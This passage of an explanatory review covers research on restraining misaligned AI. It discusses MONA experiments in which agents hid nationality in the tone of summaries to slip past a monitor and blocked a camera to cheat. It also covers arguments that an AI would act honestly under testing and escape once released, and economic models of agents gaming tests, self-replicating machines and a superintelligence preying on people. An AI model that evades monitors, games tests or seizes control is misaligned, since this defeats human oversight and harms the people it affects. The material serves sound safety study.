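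In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English rather than Welsh, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely penalised it. The MONA-trained model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

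The third setting was a grid world where an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. When the agent optimised many steps ahead, it learned to block the camera and push in two blocks. Farquhar and colleagues varied this horizon and found that longer horizons made the cheating more common. But when the approval scores were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well.

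The source of approval was critical. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval score. The hidden signals about nationality came back because the score again depended on outcomes.

An overseer who uses economic forecasts to decide which plans to approve could approve a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as one way to give an overseer more foresight. But they note that traders may foresee a high reward without mentioning that the system will earn it in an unwanted way. If traders bet on whether clips will cost one cent next year, a plan to buy every clip maker could raise the odds of that price and so win approval.

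### What MONA leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent a single harmful action, and the AI still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. A longer horizon doesn't always produce higher-scoring behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case where an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. They also expect MONA to reduce performance, since an overseer would reject a brilliant plan that no human understood. In early 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems but proposed it for more capable ones.

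They also tried an economic test, which was inconclusive. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. The researchers expected the agents to learn from ordinary training to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes used their opening bids as a code for how much they could pay, but they always went back to competing. Since ordinary training produced no stable cartel, the researchers couldn't tell whether MONA would prevent one.

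A deeper objection is that a system trained on one-step rewards can still plan far ahead. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs by predicting one word at a time, and a model might learn long-term aims from other parts of its training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacking. Supporters of approval instead argue that an overseer whose judgement is slightly wrong is still unlikely to approve of a catastrophe, whereas a small mistake in an ordinary reward can make one the best plan.

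*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rates this kind of training above other ways of limiting optimisation, because the approval can restore some of the long-term planning that a short horizon removes. Later results show that performance depends heavily on the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports data released from the original camera experiments, in which a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with ideal approval, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with simple classifiers that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

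That run is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. Heath also proposes a financial version, in which a trading system hides the same kind of rare, ruinous risk as the AI that sold disaster insurance. Nobody has run that test yet, though it would be more informative for economic goals than the test with a camera and two blocks.

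### Should anyone build long-term planners?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. On this view, an AI capable of managing a country's GDP over twenty years would be too dangerous to build, however carefully its developers defined GDP.

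The argument about testing is the strongest part of the case. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, presents it as a dilemma. Testers can learn whether an AI would escape human control only by giving it a chance to escape. If they use a simulation instead, an AI that recognises the simulation has nothing to gain from seizing the simulated market, and it has a good reason to trade honestly until its release.

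*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that a system must keep pursuing a target despite obstacles to do well on long, hard tasks. If so, the persistence that makes a long-term planner dangerous also makes it useful, and banning such planners would give up much of the benefit. The argument also gives less reason to expect a capable planner that doesn't resist interference.

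It's also hard to say which systems a ban should cover. Language models already run simulated businesses for a year at a time, and few people would consider those models dangerous enough to ban. Regulators often judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it. *Position* (2025) argues that computing power is a poor guide and proposes regulating AI agents by how autonomously they act. Autonomy would be easier to observe than a planning horizon, since a log can record how many actions an AI took without human approval but not how far ahead it was planning. A rule based on autonomy could still miss an AI that asked permission for every step of a harmful ten-year plan.

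A developer might also comply with a limit on the period a goal covers by starting a new AI every January, with a goal that counts only that year. No AI in the series would gain from a takeover whose benefits came after its year ended, unless it cared about the other AIs' scores. But if each AI could leave notes for the next, as the agents in the pricing experiments did for themselves, the series could carry out a plan lasting longer than any one AI's year.

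## Whether market prices restrain a misaligned AI

The case for an economic goal also assumes that an AI that benefits from a working economy will behave acceptably towards the people in it. Ordinary markets partly support this assumption, because a firm that wastes resources loses money. A few economists have asked whether the same pressure would restrain an AI whose aims differ from its owner's. Their answers depend mostly on how powerful the AI is and whether it still needs human labor.

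### An agent that divides its computing power

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models an economy of many small firms. Each firm owns an amount A of computing capacity and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent diverts an amount b to a task the owner doesn't want and uses the remaining A − b for useful work. In Pinter's running example, a software company's agent can either write good software or find ways to pass tests without doing so. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity.

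The agent chooses b to maximise

m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b).

Here Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unwanted task, which rises more slowly as b grows. X is total diversion across all firms. A larger X makes a shared loss more likely, such as an attack that spreads from one firm to others. The factor m(X) is the share of profits that firms can expect to keep given this risk. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all income, m = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

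The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to profit as to the score:

m(X)Π′(A − b) = f′(b).

Π′ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and f′ is the extra score from one more unit of diversion. Pinter sets f′(b) = ψ/(b₀ + b), where ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score and b₀ determines how quickly the extra score falls as diversion increases. If the first unit of diversion would reduce expected profit by more than it raises the score, the agent diverts nothing, even though it has a misaligned aim.

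This result depends on the agent caring about its firm's profit. Pinter suggests that it might, because revenue pays for its computing power. An agent that cared only about the score would divert all its capacity regardless of prices.

### How falling wages encourage useful work

Suppose all the agents start to divert more. Firms then have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees at the old wage. The number of workers in the model is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ all of them again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit by diverting another unit.

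In Pinter's main example, output is proportional to L^0.4 × a^0.2, where L is labour and a is useful AI. If all the agents halve their useful work, output and wages fall by 13%, and the profit from one more unit of useful AI rises by 74%. Even at the old wage, that profit would have risen by 59%, because useful AI had become scarcer within each firm. The fall in wages, which makes workers poorer, therefore accounts for the smaller part of the restraint.

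### Why the same economy can end well or badly

The risk of a shared loss weakens this restraint. A loss reduces profits but not the agent's score, since the agent has already passed its tests. If agents expect more diversion elsewhere, they expect their firms to keep less profit. They then have less reason to do useful work, so they divert more themselves.

Pinter sets the chance of a common loss at 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. With ξ = 5 and a loss that destroys 99% of output, the example has three equilibria. In each one, agents divert exactly as much as they expect each other to.

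| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Expected human consumption (1 = no diversion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.015 |

The agents have the same aims and the firms have the same technology in every row. When agents expect little diversion, useful work is worthwhile and they divert little. When they expect a disaster, they pursue the test score instead, which makes the disaster likely. The outcome at 35% is unstable, because a small rise in expected diversion leads to an actual rise about 1.4 times as large. At 3%, the actual rise is about 0.6 times as large, so the disturbance fades.

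Small changes in ψ, the weight agents place on the score, can also matter a great deal. The example uses ψ = 0.023. If ψ were about 18% higher, above 0.0272, only the high-diversion equilibrium would remain. To rule that equilibrium out, ψ would have to be below about 0.0167.

Few accidents destroy 99% of output, so the example shows an unlikely outcome that could still happen. The feedback also disappears if a common loss reduces the agent's score by the same proportion as profits. This favours goals like the one-cent price, which an AI could not achieve in a collapsed economy. But small agents might still divert too much, because each has almost no effect on the total risk.

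### Estimates that came from language models

To estimate likely magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for plausible parameter values for a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each set of central answers led to a single equilibrium. Across these equilibria, diversion ranged from 1% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss ranged from 0.1% to 1.3%. The risk of a common loss raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

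These values do not come from observing how much capacity real agents divert, and the low diversion was largely an assumption. Pinter asked how strongly agents value the unwanted task relative to profit, and most of the models gave an estimate of how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. The models also generated 36 scenarios, two of which implied chances of common loss of about 68% and 83%.

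The estimates also assume that each agent is too small to affect wages, which would not hold for a very powerful AI. Pinter separately considers a controller that directs the agents of many firms, as a large AI provider might. For a controller with a share α of all firms, the profit side of the agent's condition has an extra factor:

1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ.

Here ℓ and γ are the exponents on labour and useful AI (0.4 and 0.2 in the main example), and e is the proportional fall in m for each extra unit of diversion. The term −ℓα makes diversion more attractive, because diversion lowers the wages the controller's own firms pay. The last term makes it less attractive, because those firms bear more of the risk.

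If one controller ran every firm in the example with three equilibria, the factor would be about 15 at zero diversion, and the controller would divert nothing. But with the values from one of Claude's responses, the factor falls to about 0.42. With those values, many small agents would divert 2% of capacity, while a single controller would divert about 45%. The risk of a common loss is low in that case, and the controller gains from the fall in wages that restrains small agents, because it pays workers less.

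### Checks, charges and a second industry

Owners can reduce ψ by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that are harder to game, so that each firm's agent diverts less. But when all firms do this, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. Pinter finds that firms may buy too much verification if there is no common risk. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification does make people better off, because agents divert less while useful output stays about the same.

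Firms in the one-industry model also install too much AI, since each ignores its effect on wages and on the common risk. In one example they install 1 unit of capacity, although 0.86 would be best for people. This suggests charging firms for capacity, but a second industry can reverse the result. In another example, AI agents at software firms divert 61% of their capacity and those at device makers divert 0.25%. Adding AI to the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the agents at software firms do more useful work. Each unit of capacity added to devices lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, while each unit added to software raises it by 0.634.

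A small charge would therefore help people if it fell on software capacity but harm them if it fell on device capacity, so regulators would need good data to know which industry to charge. The benefit of expanding the device industry disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a more direct way to price harm, based on a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each participant reports how much it values every option. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges participants for the losses they impose on others. If another batch of clips is worth 50 to a paperclip maximiser but causes everyone else a loss of 80, the mechanism chooses to stop production. This accounts for harm that ordinary prices leave out, but it works only if the AI accepts the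 decision. It also fails if the AI values more clips so highly that its gain always exceeds everyone else's loss.

### Machines that copy themselves

Pinter keeps the agents' aims fixed, whereas Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let the market determine which kinds of AI multiply. In their model, each machine makes up to h copies of itself before it makes anything for people. In an efficient economy h = 1, so a machine replaces itself and people get the rest of its output. But a copying error might create a machine with h = 1.01.

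If buyers understand every machine's software perfectly, prices can solve the problem. Machines with h above 1 sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to supply the electricity they would need to make extra copies. If buyers see only a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made, the efficient economy is unstable no matter how accurate the signal is. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing. This happens even though people own the firms and can unplug any machine.

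Prices fail here because small deviations are hard to detect. Suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1, with larger errors steadily rarer up to that limit. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is detected 12.5% of the time. If buyers destroy the copies whenever this happens, it leaves 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies on average, and machines like it die out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only 0.5% of the time. It leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies on average, so machines like it slowly spread.

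The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. At 1.005 copies per generation, the number of such machines doubles in about 140 generations. With a signal ten times as accurate, even machines with the best-placed deviation could need about 14,000 generations to double in number. Better monitoring might therefore delay the catastrophe for a very long time. The proof also requires errors near the limit to be vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with h = 1.01 would reveal itself 5% of the time, and buyers could eliminate it.

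The model also assumes that machines copy their own software onto new hardware and that nobody corrects the copying errors. People disagree about how well evolution describes AI. *The Selfish Machine* rejects a related argument, that natural selection will give AI systems a drive for dominance, as unconvincing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports on a scientific paper that claims AI systems capable of evolving are arriving. Companies currently choose which systems to copy, so the model better fits a future in which AIs build their successors with little human review.

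### An AI that can take what it wants

The AIs in these models can waste resources or multiply, but they can't seize people's property. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers a superintelligence that can. It gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc for its paperclips.

If governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish, people may be able to move some production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If they have nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason to leave them something, because people who lose everything stop producing. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, who can gain more from taxing their subjects year after year than from robbing them once.

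Suppose the AI gets S by taking everything in the first year and s in each later year, or T every year by taxing. It prefers to tax if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is its discount factor. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan.

Even an AI with only one chance to take zinc might pay for it. People could produce just enough to live on, which would leave little to steal, and the AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. This works if buying zinc is worth more to the AI than ignoring people, even after it discounts for the delay. People must also act together, and the AI must be unable to force them to work.

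Thompson concludes that full predation occurs only if sanctions, escape and patience all fail. That is too optimistic, because the AI in the model can't replace people. If it could, patience would protect them only while they were its best source of zinc. Suppose the AI could spend 200 on mining robots and earn 50 a year from them, instead of 40 a year from taxes. With a discount factor of δ, the extra 10 a year is worth 10/(1 − δ), so the AI would replace people if δ were above 0.95. It would tax them if δ were 0.8, but at 0.99 it would take their mines and do without them.

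People also can't rely on escape, because rival AIs could agree not to compete for them, much as some models agreed not to compete on price in Vending-Bench. Avoiding full predation is also a low standard. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people, and argues that it would then provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the people's output. An AI that needed an economy could keep one running this way.

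### When people's work is worth less than their keep

Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want zinc from human miners. Even if the AI were better at mining, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power. A forum post, *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage*, bases a safety proposal on this argument. In its example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers leaves the power stations to people and pays them with food and cures for diseases.

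Suppose that in a day, an AI running on one computer could find 1,000 primes or service 100 machines, while a person could find one prime or service ten machines. To service ten machines, the AI would give up finding 100 primes, while the person would give up finding only one. Both gain if the AI hires the person to service ten machines for pay worth between 1 and 100 primes.

A commenter objected that an AI has no fixed size, since it can use more resources to run more copies of itself. If the energy and land that keep one person alive could instead power a fifth of a computer, they would yield 200 primes a day, while the person's work saves the AI only 100. The person still has a comparative advantage in servicing machines, but the AI gains more by taking the resources. The post's author asked whether the argument would work if AIs couldn't copy or improve themselves. The reply was that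 an AI might still do better by manipulating or defrauding people than by trading with them.

The proposal also requires an objective that the AI can never fully achieve, because an AI that had finished its task could use its spare capacity to do people's jobs itself. Designers who rely on comparative advantage therefore could not cap the AI's goal, even though a cap is one of the few features that weaken its reason to seize control.

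Partial automation looks less bleak in Pinter's model. When the share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65% to 55% and AI capacity stays the same, diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6%, because useful AI work pays better. Wages fall by about 11%. Scarcity also becomes a weaker restraint, because halving useful AI then raises the return on another unit by 46% rather than 57%. If no task needed people, the return wouldn't rise at all. People would still receive the profits, but only because Pinter assumes that they own the firms and that the AI doesn't interfere with their ownership.

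An AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. They would have to offer something it wanted and couldn't easily take or make.

### Fear of a more powerful successor

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a paperclip maximiser might choose not to acquire power, for reasons that don't depend on trade with people. He assumes that an AI improves itself by writing a new AI and switching it on. A new AI designed to gain power would be stronger than its maker, and the maker would have as much trouble controlling it as people would have controlling a superintelligence. The new AI might then take the resources that its maker wanted for paperclips, so the maker does better not to create it.

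Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, accepts that this argument fails if an AI can improve without creating a successor, or if it learns to control one with complete confidence. Thompson's superintelligence is strong enough to control any AI it creates, so the risk of losing control of a successor would not restrain it. Gans sees a greater risk in a person deliberately building an AI whose goal is power.

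Building a successor is also a gamble, like trying to take over a market, because the successor might not stay loyal. An AI that counts clips would accept a small chance of loyalty if a loyal successor could make vastly more clips. If the AI instead had a capped goal that it could probably reach without help, it would need to be almost certain that the successor would stay loyal. Gans's argument therefore works better for an AI with a capped goal than for the unlimited paperclip maximiser he wrote about.
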